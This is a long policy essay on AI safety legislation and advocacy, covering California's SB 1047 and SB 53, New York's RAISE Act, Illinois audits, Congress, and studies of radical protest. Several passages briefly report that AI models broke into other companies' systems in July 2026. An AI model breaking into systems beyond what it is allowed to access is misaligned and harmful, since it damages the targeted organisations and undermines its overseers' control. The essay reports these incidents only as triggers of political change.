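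Bores and Gounardes had also learned from the defeat. Their bill had no shutdown requirement, and Gounardes said he had designed it to avoid discouraging start-ups and academic researchers, which critics had often said SB 1047 would do. The bill lost its audit requirement before the final vote. Encode campaigned for it, and one of the group's lawyers had also worked on SB 1047. The pessimistic supporter was therefore wrong that there would be no second attempt, but partly right about imitation, since some of the same people were involved.

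Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or weaken the bill. She signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments replaced much of the text with duties similar to those in SB 53. They also removed the ban on dangerous releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and set up an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the result while asking for a federal law.

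Hochul said the law built on California's framework. Politicians do look to California, as Leicht assumed, but here the governor followed the law that the state had passed rather than the veto.

The California and New York legislatures each sent their governor a strong AI safety bill. Newsom vetoed California's, and the state got SB 53 a year later. In New York, Hochul negotiated the bill down over about six months to a law slightly stronger than SB 53. Bores and Gounardes might have got the same result by asking for a copy of SB 53, but it's hard to see how their stronger request made the law weaker, and it may have helped them bargain.

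New York is weaker evidence about what happens when a state acts first, because Hochul, unlike Newsom, could point to a law that a large technology state had already accepted.

Leicht's argument also considers what politicians would learn from the veto, but not from the votes before it. Suppose a legislator in another state thinks the case for a safety law is equally likely to be strong or weak. Suppose also that California's two chambers would pass such a bill half the time if the case were strong and a quarter of the time if it were weak, and that the governor would veto a passed bill 40 percent of the time if the case were strong and 70 percent if it were weak. A legislator who considers only the veto should lower their confidence that the case is strong from 50 to 36 percent. One who also considers the votes should raise it to 53 percent.

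The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a narrow defeat can be mildly good publicity. A bill that failed in its first committee would not bring this benefit. A legislator who noticed only the headline would react as Leicht feared.

### Independent audits return

Illinois went further than either of them on independent audits, one of the duties California had given up. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires audits every year from 2028. SB 1047 would have required them from 2026, so the veto delayed this duty by about two years. If the leading developers all do business in Illinois, audits there may affect their conduct in other states too.

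In September 2026 Newsom reportedly signed two California bills on who should do this kind of checking. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote one of them, AB 1405. In 2024 she chaired the Assembly committee that examined SB 1047, and she voted for the bill on the floor. The 2025 version of AB 1405 required people who audit AI systems to register with the state and follow rules of conduct.

The other was State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which Fathom, a non-profit, promoted. It proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. As introduced in 2025, it offered certified developers some protection against lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Unlike SB 1047, it tried to win companies over by giving them something they wanted, but this alarmed consumer groups, who saw the protection as a gift to the industry.

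These bills show that legislators still considered outside checks on AI developers a respectable idea. In 2024, critics had argued that audits were premature because nobody had yet agreed what good practice was. The bills don't restore what SB 1047 would have done, though. A register of auditors doesn't require anyone to hire one, and certification under the original SB 813 was voluntary.

### Why the later laws passed

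Losing SB 1047 may have done no lasting harm. Wiener, two of his three sponsors and the governor who had vetoed the bill produced a law together within a year, which would be surprising if the campaign had destroyed anyone's credibility or access. The advocates did lose the release ban and the audits when Newsom rejected them, but they wouldn't have had those without a bill either.

It also seems unlikely that SB 1047 caused a backlash in California. Newsom's veto led to his expert group, and many of the ideas in SB 53 came from that group or from SB 1047. The strongest argument that SB 1047 did harm is that a bill like SB 53 might have passed in 2024 if Wiener had started with it, and California would have had the same disclosure duties a year earlier. But SB 53 probably looked moderate to companies and Newsom because they remembered SB 1047. The evidence isn't enough to separate these effects.

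Leicht's forecast about organised opposition has held up better than his others. Industry-funded groups later spent heavily against a legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and some politicians in Washington have tried to block state AI laws. Companies that dislike regulation had other reasons to support both efforts, including hundreds of state AI bills unrelated to catastrophe. But the industry had also seen one state's bill, SB 1047, come within one signature of binding all frontier AI development.

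Another explanation is that advocates succeeded because they learned to ask for less. SB 53 fits this explanation well and supports the view of Soares's friend that a weaker SB 1047 might have passed. New York fits less well, since the legislature there passed a strong bill and the governor weakened it. Illinois then added a duty that SB 53's sponsors had left out. The sequence looks more like Levin's ratchet, in which a small law makes the next one easier to pass, except that in California it began with the defeat of a strong bill.

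Late in the fight over SB 1047, Encode recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The policy writer Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, noted in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that some of them dismissed the possibility of an AI catastrophe and simply disliked AI. Such allies can bring more votes, but they make it harder for advocates to claim that they only want to prevent disasters. In *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, MacKenzie describes a gentler approach by his group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wrote to Pelosi and other members of Congress who had opposed the bill and asked them to lead on the parts they had said they liked.

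Events may instead have led to the later laws, with advocacy making little difference, but this explanation fits some laws better than others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their models' break-ins in the summer of 2026, long after Newsom and Hochul had signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The Illinois legislature normally finishes its main session at the end of May, so it had probably passed SB 315 before most of the news came out. Only the California bills of September 2026 clearly came afterwards, and legislators had introduced both the year before.

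Slower changes could still have helped AI bills pass in 2025. AI models were becoming much more capable, and Newsom's experts noted that developers were reporting greater risks from biological and other weapons. It had been easier for Lofgren to call such risks hypothetical in 2024. Such changes make a legislature more willing to act, but they don't determine what its laws contain. The safety plans, incident reports and computing thresholds in the 2025 laws had already appeared in SB 1047.

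A lighter bill and better evidence of danger together seem to explain the change in California more convincingly than either does alone. Wiener asked for less at the same time as the experts reported and the models improved, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

These laws are also all successes, and they all come from states with large Democratic majorities. If a legislator in Ohio or Texas planned a safety bill in 2024 and dropped it after reading about the veto, that decision would not appear in any bill record. Testing Leicht's claim fairly would require finding such legislators, for instance by asking those who had requested drafts of AI safety bills before the veto what they did next.

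## Congress and the two parties' positions on AI safety

The clearest written evidence that members of Congress have doubted AI safety researchers is a December 2023 letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that had just set up an AI Safety Institute and planned to pay outside groups for research. Six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, urged NIST to be careful about what it funded (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). They included Zoe Lofgren, who opposed SB 1047 the following year, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chaired a subcommittee.

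The letter complained that AI safety researchers often relied on each other's findings and that few of their papers had gone through rigorous outside review. It asked NIST to hold these researchers to the same standards as other federally funded scientists.

This was a loss of credibility with both parties. But the six objected to the quality of the research, not to anyone's manners or demands. Advocacy may still have contributed indirectly, because the committee had little reason to examine the field until the government proposed to fund it.

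The signers didn't turn against the institute despite their doubts. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a year later Obernolte proposed making it permanent by law. His draft would have given it $100 million a year for three years, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

### Two congressmen who became more sceptical

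Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that even he was "freaked out" by advanced AI, and he called for regulation. He also signed that year's statement on extinction risk. By 2024 he was leading the House's task force on AI with Obernolte, and he told Politico that being scared of frontier models wasn't enough to justify a law and that he would need to know what specific harm it was meant to stop.

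That April, Obernolte told Politico that requiring licences for frontier AI would be "the wrong path". He expected serious harms from AI, but not "an army of evil robots", and thought his colleagues had become more realistic about this.

Politico attributed the change of mood to a lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta, which argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict rules would help China. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that 460 organisations lobbied on AI in 2023, nearly three times as many as the year before. Corporations and their trade groups hired 85 percent of the people who lobbied on AI in 2023, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations*.

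Lawmakers and lobbyists considered the industry's campaign successful because Congress hadn't passed any AI regulation. This is weak evidence that the campaign worked, since Congress passes few major laws on any subject. Obernolte's comments are better evidence because they came after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. But he had already signed the letter to NIST, so he may have been sceptical before most of them took place.

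Safety advocates might have contributed to the scepticism. Obernolte's remark about robots suggests that the more dramatic warnings were easy to mock. Lieu's complaint was different, and advocates could have answered it by describing a specific danger and how a law would reduce it. Neither man said advocates had annoyed him.

Whatever made Obernolte and Lieu sceptical in 2024 didn't turn them permanently against safety legislation, since both later supported binding rules of some kind. Obernolte co-wrote a bill in 2026 that would require independent audits, which is compatible with his opposition to licences. In September 2026, Lieu called for a federal law requiring a "kill switch" to shut down AI models.

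### Biden's executive order

In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. One of Green-Lowe's readers blamed the order for turning Republicans against AI safety. The party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, and Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office. A few weeks later, Vice President J.D. Vance told an international summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI Safety."

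The sequence makes the claim plausible, but Biden's order also dealt with civil rights, workers and consumer protection. Republicans said in their platform that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, which sounds more like an objection to those parts than to safety tests. Some Republicans also supported strong rules throughout. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and a Democratic colleague proposed a licensing system a month before the order. In 2025, after Trump had repealed it, they introduced a bill requiring developers to submit advanced models for government testing.

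Green-Lowe attributed Republican opposition to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden had done. He found that Republican staffers in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were mostly waiting to learn the new administration's official position. He thought early Republican endorsements could have prevented the problem.

He also thought the order achieved too little to justify the political risk. A company could have reported that its model seemed dangerous and then released it anyway. Preventing that would have required legislation, which the order made harder to pass. The reader replied that reporting a danger gives a company a strong incentive to fix it, and that executive action appeals to people who think Congress won't act in time.

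Events since then mostly support Green-Lowe's view that the opposition was weak. Republicans have co-written safety bills, and Trump's White House now wants AI companies to hire outside auditors. But a Republican sponsor might not have been enough to prevent opposition, since the White House opposed Utah's HB 286 even though a Republican wrote it.

### How AI bills became partisan in the states

*How new issues become polarized*, by Robin Jacobson with Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff, examines how AI became a partisan issue in state legislatures. The researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also reviewed the committee testimony, speeches and votes on four laws from Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

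The survey took place almost two years before Biden's order. The parties largely agreed that AI posed risks but disagreed about some of its uses and how to regulate it.

| State legislators' answers | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to lighter oversight | 67% | 38% |
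| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

About two-thirds of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no clear difference between the parties. But Republicans were 31 percentage points less likely to support giving the government more AI expertise and capacity. So Biden's order can't have caused all of the disagreement over regulation.

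These figures are rough. Fewer than 2 percent of those invited took part, and nobody from California or Texas did. Only about 43 respondents were Democrats and 84 were Republicans, so the 29-point gap on formal regulation has a margin of error of about 17 points, even if the people who answered were typical.

The researchers identify four possible triggers of partisan division: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue seems to belong to.

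Idaho's 2019 law on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial is an example of the first trigger. Supporters initially warned of racial bias, and some Republicans denied that there was a problem. The bill's Republican sponsor then emphasised transparency and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free from bias. The amended bill passed unanimously. The bail insurance industry also helped draft the bill, because the software threatened its business.

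In Illinois, Republican support for AI rules seems to have depended on what the rules required. Both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, even though it included no penalties.

Advocates can also trigger partisan division. In Colorado, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI, while business groups testified against it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The following year, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition and only two witnesses opposed it. That bill attracted more Republican votes, including some from legislators who had spoken against the insurance bill.

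The researchers conclude that advocates associated with one party can provoke the other, while academics can help keep an issue bipartisan. The evidence is suggestive at best. The two Colorado bills dealt with different subjects. Insurers were united against the first, while the police and other users of facial recognition were divided over the second. Republicans might have voted the same way if the witnesses had swapped places. The study also covered only bills that became law, so it would have missed any advocates who made an issue so partisan that nothing passed.

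None of the four laws concerned catastrophic risk or involved AI safety groups. Losing control of an AI system is a new problem that isn't clearly associated with either party, which should help safety advocates. But their preferred solutions may not help them, because a licensing agency is a bigger and stricter version of what Republican respondents already disliked. A strong bill could therefore become partisan even if its supporters are polite.

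According to the study, early agreement can also be shallow. Republicans may accept a mild rule because it imposes little burden and might forestall a stricter one, while Democrats may support it as a first step towards something stronger. The agreement then breaks down once somebody proposes a stricter rule.

### Attempts to block state AI laws

In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years by adding a moratorium to a large budget bill. The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

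AI safety groups had campaigned against the moratorium, and almost every senator voted to remove it. This suggests that advocates had not made AI regulation unacceptable to Republicans. But senators agreed less than the vote implies. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it only after a compromise with another Republican collapsed.

Safety groups were also a small part of the opposition. Leicht's *The Flood* describes the coalition as "almost impossibly broad", with child safety groups, labour unions and right-wing populists. Many members cared little about extinction. The vote shows that Republicans were willing to be on the same side as safety advocates, but not that the advocates had persuaded them.

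Trump kept trying to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. Its framework said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to Common Dreams' *Trump AI Framework Would Deliver 'Big Tech's Top Policy Priority'*.

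Trump's opposition affected Republican states most directly. Bills stalled in Louisiana and Missouri because the administration resisted them, according to the Associated Press's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis backed a bill with parental controls for AI. The state Senate passed it overwhelmingly, but the House did not pass it.

The White House said it objected because of competition with China and the cost of following fifty sets of rules. It might also have disliked safety advocates, but those objections would have applied to their bills either way. The objections don't seem to have come from Republican voters. In a Quinnipiac poll in March 2026, about six in ten Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, as did nine in ten Democrats.

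### The Trahan-Obernolte bill

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It offered safety advocates and the industry a trade. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans and let independent auditors check every six months that they were following them. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. In return, the draft would bar states from regulating AI model development for three years.

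The federal audit and disclosure rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI.

Two Republicans and two other Democrats supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, opposed any limit on state laws. Lieu and his fellow leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026)). Two weeks later, more than 130 groups asked congressional leaders to reject it. An adviser at the organisation that convened them accused Obernolte and Trahan of trying to give the heads of technology companies "what they desire most" (Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress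 to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026)).

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had written politely to SB 1047's opponents in 2024, ran advertisements against Trahan, including one that showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. According to Leicht, the ads left out the draft's safety rules and linked the block on state laws to murders and school shootings.

Leicht thinks this may frighten off lawmakers who care about AI safety but want to compromise, since they might expect "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it". He concedes that the draft probably wouldn't have passed anyway. He also concedes that the groups' strategy was reasonable, because they expected a better deal later and needed to keep allies who would never trade away state laws. He admits that he liked the draft.

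The campaign against Trahan is a good test of whether advocates can safely antagonise a friendly lawmaker. She kept working on AI safety, although Hall and Deardorff's theory suggests that antagonising her should harm the advocates, because lobbyists depend on lawmakers who already want to help. She and Obernolte introduced the safety part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and her office quoted nine organisations praising it. On November 19 she announced that her revised version would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one, which is much closer to what her critics wanted.

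She might have changed the bill for other reasons. The announcement came about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, which made Republican support less important to her. Politico reported that the new version also included rules for companies that use AI to build better AI, a danger that had received far more attention by then. The advertisements may have had no effect, but they evidently didn't drive her away.

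The bill may have lost its Republican co-author because of the change. Obernolte hadn't joined the revised version by early December, though Trahan said they were still talking. If he never does, advocates will have helped replace a weaker bipartisan bill with a stronger one backed only by Democrats. There is also no way to know how many lawmakers saw the advertisements and decided to work on something else.

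### After the break-ins

Members of both parties responded to the July 2026 incidents, in which AI models broke into other companies' systems. Hawley opened a Senate investigation into OpenAI and sent its chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions. He called the company's conduct "reckless" (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Hawley had favoured licensing for years, so the break-ins probably gave him an opportunity to act more than they changed his mind.

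Bernie Sanders planned a closed briefing for senators of both parties and invited Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Tegmark's invitation suggests that he hadn't lost access by asking for a pause, at least to a sympathetic senator. Sanders then introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill would also restrict systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations until a federal review process was running (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). That threshold is a tenth of California's.

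More surprisingly, Cruz and John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, negotiated a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. People familiar with the talks told Semafor that the main reason was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. If that account is right, a blunt warning about extinction persuaded two powerful Republicans to consider a law.

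That is encouraging for people who want to speak openly, but the sources were anonymous. Unlike most advocates, Coxon had given up a job at a leading AI company, so lawmakers had an unusually good reason to think he was sincere. He also spoke two months after the break-ins, which had made loss of control easier to imagine.

A draft from Senate negotiators that September would have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". Hashim and colleagues' early December list of serious frontier AI bills didn't include one from Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar.

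In September, OpenAI also emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational" safety legislation. Lawmakers who became more interested that month were therefore hearing similar requests from safety advocates and from the company whose models had caused the most serious incident.

Trump preferred voluntary measures. In September he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It mostly committed them to steps such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. AP notes that the accord left room for later regulation and that Trump encouraged the industry's "self-policing". A White House group called the SI Force then gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors.

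Safety advocates had asked for outside audits for years, including in SB 1047, so the accord adopted one of their ideas without making it law. They probably weren't the ones who persuaded Trump, since the companies had accepted the idea by then and he had just watched several of them disclose break-ins. Still, the accord suggests that audits have probably not become a purely Democratic cause.

The strongest bills came after the midterms. The SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, is from Utah, where the White House had helped defeat a much milder state bill in the spring. The House also has a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. One of its three leaders is Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. If Sanders's proposed ban had made the subject seem extreme, some of these Republicans would presumably have avoided it.

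Disputes among Democrats now have little to do with advocates. Lieu and Bill Foster want a special House committee on AI with subpoena power. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own committees' authority, according to Lau and colleagues.

### Separating advocacy from the other causes

The July break-ins can't have caused the 99 to 1 vote or the Trahan-Obernolte draft, because both came first. Lawyers at DLA Piper thought the draft's rules for frontier developers drew on laws from California, New York and Illinois. Safety groups had sponsored or campaigned for some of those laws, so this is the clearest way their work reached Congress.

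The break-ins best explain the change between June and December. The June draft relied on disclosure, audits and fines, while all three leading December bills would let the government block dangerous models. Advocates had supported that idea long before the break-ins, so they probably deserve some credit for making it available, but they hadn't got it into a leading House bill by themselves.

Party leaders and committee politics best explain why nothing has passed. Obernolte and Trahan's original draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills. In July, the Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". A senior Republican and much of the industry supported his package,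 so offence at safety advocates is unlikely to have caused the delay.

Industry lobbying is harder to assess. In the survey of state legislators, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as sources to listen to about AI, so companies may have influenced Republicans in ways that left no public record. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reports that the White House's wish to see frontier companies succeed largely drowned out talk of regulating them in 2025. Advocates in Washington at the time could easily have mistaken this for a reaction to their own behaviour.

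Being associated with one party could still hurt AI safety advocates in the new Congress. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, so they need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans, assuming every member voted and no Democrat defected. So far, the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

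## Protest, mass campaigns and election money

Advocates who lobby congressional offices depend on being believed. In 2025 some AI safety advocates decided that credibility wasn't enough and began to organise voters too, through protests, a popular book and training for new campaigners. Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that these efforts would probably do more harm than good, including to the experts who kept working through private meetings.

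### Leicht's case against a movement

Part of the argument is about guilt by association. Few people outside the field know the case for AI safety in detail, so a rowdy protest could become the main thing they know about it. Opponents would then blame every AI safety group for what the protesters did, and could cite shared donors as proof that the groups belong together. Leicht thinks the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had funded AI safety work, already hurt the field in the same way.

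He also fears that organising public concern would make it look fake. A politician who receives 5,000 letters about AI cares less about the writers' votes than about the larger number of voters who may quietly agree with them. Suppose each spontaneous letter represents 20 silent voters, but each letter prompted by a funded campaign represents only two. The politician would then infer 100,000 worried voters if the letters were spontaneous and 10,000 if they were prompted. If opponents can show that a campaign prompted some of the letters, the politician may discount all of them.

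Leicht attributes the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws partly to opposition that looked authentic. He thinks the only reason nobody convincingly dismissed that opposition as astroturfing was that PauseAI, a group that wants to halt frontier AI development, played such a small part in it.

Leicht also worries that a movement would ask for the wrong things. Useful AI policy changes with the technology, but a crowd needs a simple demand and may treat any change to it as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because they can tell from road deaths whether they are succeeding, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht thought rules starting at 10^25 training operations would already be unworkable in 2025, but the bill Sanders introduced a year later used that threshold.

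He also expects more popular causes to take over any movement that grows large. He instead recommends narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as Encode, which has combined its youth campaigning with work on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse.

### The case for going to the public

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, argued the opposite in 2023. She said AI safety had put nearly all its effort into an "inside game" of research and quiet influence and neglected the "outside game" of public pressure. She had seen the two work together in animal advocacy. One group celebrated when the meat company Tyson invested in a start-up growing meat without animals, while another was running a social media campaign against Tyson. In her experience, radical vegans made it easier for more moderate groups to get access to institutions.

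Elmore expects that demanding a pause would make licensing look moderate by comparison and put the burden on companies to prove their products are safe. Crude demands don't trouble her. She thinks the public should say what a law must achieve, and experts and legislators can work out the text.

She concedes that loud campaigning could make AI partisan. Her worst fear is that Donald Trump will endorse a pause and his opponents will immediately reject the idea. But she thinks AI will become political anyway, and that if advocates stay quiet, voters will hear only from the companies.

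Transformer makes the related argument that politicians respond to what they think their constituents want. Alex McCoy of Humans First told the magazine that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that the groups that show up organised will shape the law.

The strongest version of this view, that lawmakers act only on what voters want, is hard to defend. A 2014 study of nearly 1,800 policy questions by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on US government policy. AI fits this pattern so far. In an August 2023 poll, 82 percent of Americans wanted AI development to go slowly and deliberately, and three years later Congress still hadn't passed a frontier AI law. Elmore and McCoy could reply that those voters weren't organised.

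A movement also needs many participants, because the politicians in Wouters and Walgrave's experiment responded most consistently to large and united protests. A San Francisco march against the AI race in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. Extinction isn't a promising theme for attracting more, since it came last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, reported a trial in March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of how much each harm made people willing to act, environmental damage scored 100 and human extinction scored 14.

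Leicht and McCoy would therefore probably agree that most members of a large AI movement would care about jobs, children or data centres. Leicht thinks extinction risk would disappear from the movement's demands, while McCoy thinks such a movement is the only way to get extinction risk onto the agenda.

### Experiments on radical and moderate groups

Research on the radical flank effect tests part of this dispute. A radical group might help a moderate one by making it look reasonable by comparison, or hurt it because people lump the two together.

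Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 people in total. Everyone read about two campaign groups. The first had either moderate or radical goals and used either moderate or radical tactics. In the climate experiment, the moderate goal was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and the radical goal was to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Moderate tactics included peaceful marches, while the radical climate activists damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The second group was moderate and was described the same way to everyone.

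The table shows average support for each group, out of 7 for animal rights and out of 100 for climate. The number before each arrow is for the moderate version of the first group, and the number after it is for the radical version. The figures for goals in the last column are approximate.

| What became radical | Support for the first group | Support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics, animal rights | 3.94 → 2.99 | 5.01 → 5.25 |
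| Goals, animal rights | 4.46 → 2.53 | 5.11 → 5.15 |
| Tactics, climate | fell | 69.3 → 73.2 |
| Goals, climate | fell | 71.0 → 71.5 |

Radical tactics helped the moderate group slightly in both experiments, by about 0.14 standard deviations. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost more than three times as much. The effect didn't depend on people's political party, and support for the wider cause didn't fall.

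The result for goals is more relevant to AI safety, where groups differ much more in what they ask for than in how they behave. Radical goals were very unpopular but had no detectable effect on support for the moderate group. In the climate experiment, that support is unlikely to have fallen by more than about 2 points out of 100. If the public treats AI groups the same way, a group that demands a ban on superintelligence may make itself unpopular without hurting a group that asks for audits.

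The experiments' design favoured this result. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made the contrast easy to notice. If months had passed, they might have remembered only that some climate activists throw stones. Nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were secretly the same. Simpson and colleagues think opponents who succeed in doing so could shrink the benefit or even turn it into harm. The experiments also compared a radical first group with a moderate one, so they can't show how the second group would have done on its own.

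Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two other experiments, run by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian students and one with 511 people in Britain. The researchers also found that extreme protests could turn people against the activists, but they found no evidence that the protests reduced support for the wider climate movement.

### Just Stop Oil and Last Generation

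In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted an end to new oil and gas licences, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab's director repeated this finding in Big Issue, citing a paper the organisation published in 2024.

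The protest probably caused only part of that rise. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil went up by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying these gives about 0.02 points, a third of the 0.06-point average increase in support. The United Nations climate conference took place at the same time and may explain much of the rest. The link between awareness and support could also have another cause, since people who follow climate news more closely would hear more about both groups.

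There was also a hint of polarisation. People who felt little connection to Friends of the Earth tended to support climate policies slightly less if they knew more about Just Stop Oil, while those who felt a strong connection tended to support them more.

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, used newspaper articles and opinion surveys to study Just Stop Oil's whole three-year campaign. They separated harm to the demand from harm to the movement, and public opinion from government policy. They found that the group hadn't turned the public or policymakers against Britain's policy of cutting net emissions to zero. The effects on support for climate activism and on the government's treatment of protesters were less clear. In July 2024 a court sentenced five members to four to five years in prison.

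A protest group can't control how newspapers cover it. Articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil were more often about civil unrest or crime than about climate change. The Daily Mail, a right-leaning paper, used "eco-zealots" in 32 percent of its articles mentioning the group over two years. The Conservative government and right-leaning papers also tried to link the protesters to the Labour Party, the sort of association that Simpson and colleagues expected to hurt moderates.

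A German study found that the effect of radical protest on attitudes to moderate activists depends on the audience and doesn't last. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used an AI model to rate 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They examined how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, affected attitudes to Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorised marches. More coverage of Last Generation over a 30-day period was associated with warmer attitudes to Fridays for Future in news articles and in comments at left-leaning outlets, but with colder attitudes in comments at right-leaning outlets. None of these patterns held over longer periods, and in left-leaning comments the long-term effect was, if anything, negative.

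People who comment on news sites aren't typical voters, and climate change was already a left-wing cause in Germany. But the right-leaning comments are a warning for AI safety groups that need Republican votes. If AI safety became a left-wing cause, disruptive protests might make people who already agreed with moderate groups somewhat more sympathetic to them, and the people those groups still had to persuade less so.

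### Do AI groups meet the conditions?

Moderates seem most likely to benefit when people can easily tell them apart from radicals. Leicht thinks people would struggle to tell moderate AI safety groups from radical ones because the groups share donors. Most of the groups also call their cause "AI safety", and many of their staff come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. A reporter or an opposing lobbyist could quickly connect a protester to a policy analyst.

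AI protests have mostly been peaceful, so opponents have little disruption to blame on anyone. Moderates can also expect little benefit from the contrast with radical groups, because in the experiments that benefit came from radical tactics, not radical goals.

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence". The Center for AI Safety had already parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him, because of clips in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted his words.

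The attack didn't visibly set back legislation. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft eight weeks later, and stronger bills followed. The attack may still have hurt individual advocates, since an office that turned down a meeting because of it would have had no reason to say so. A movement would also find an organised campaign of sabotage much harder to disown than one stranger's violence.

### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other harms

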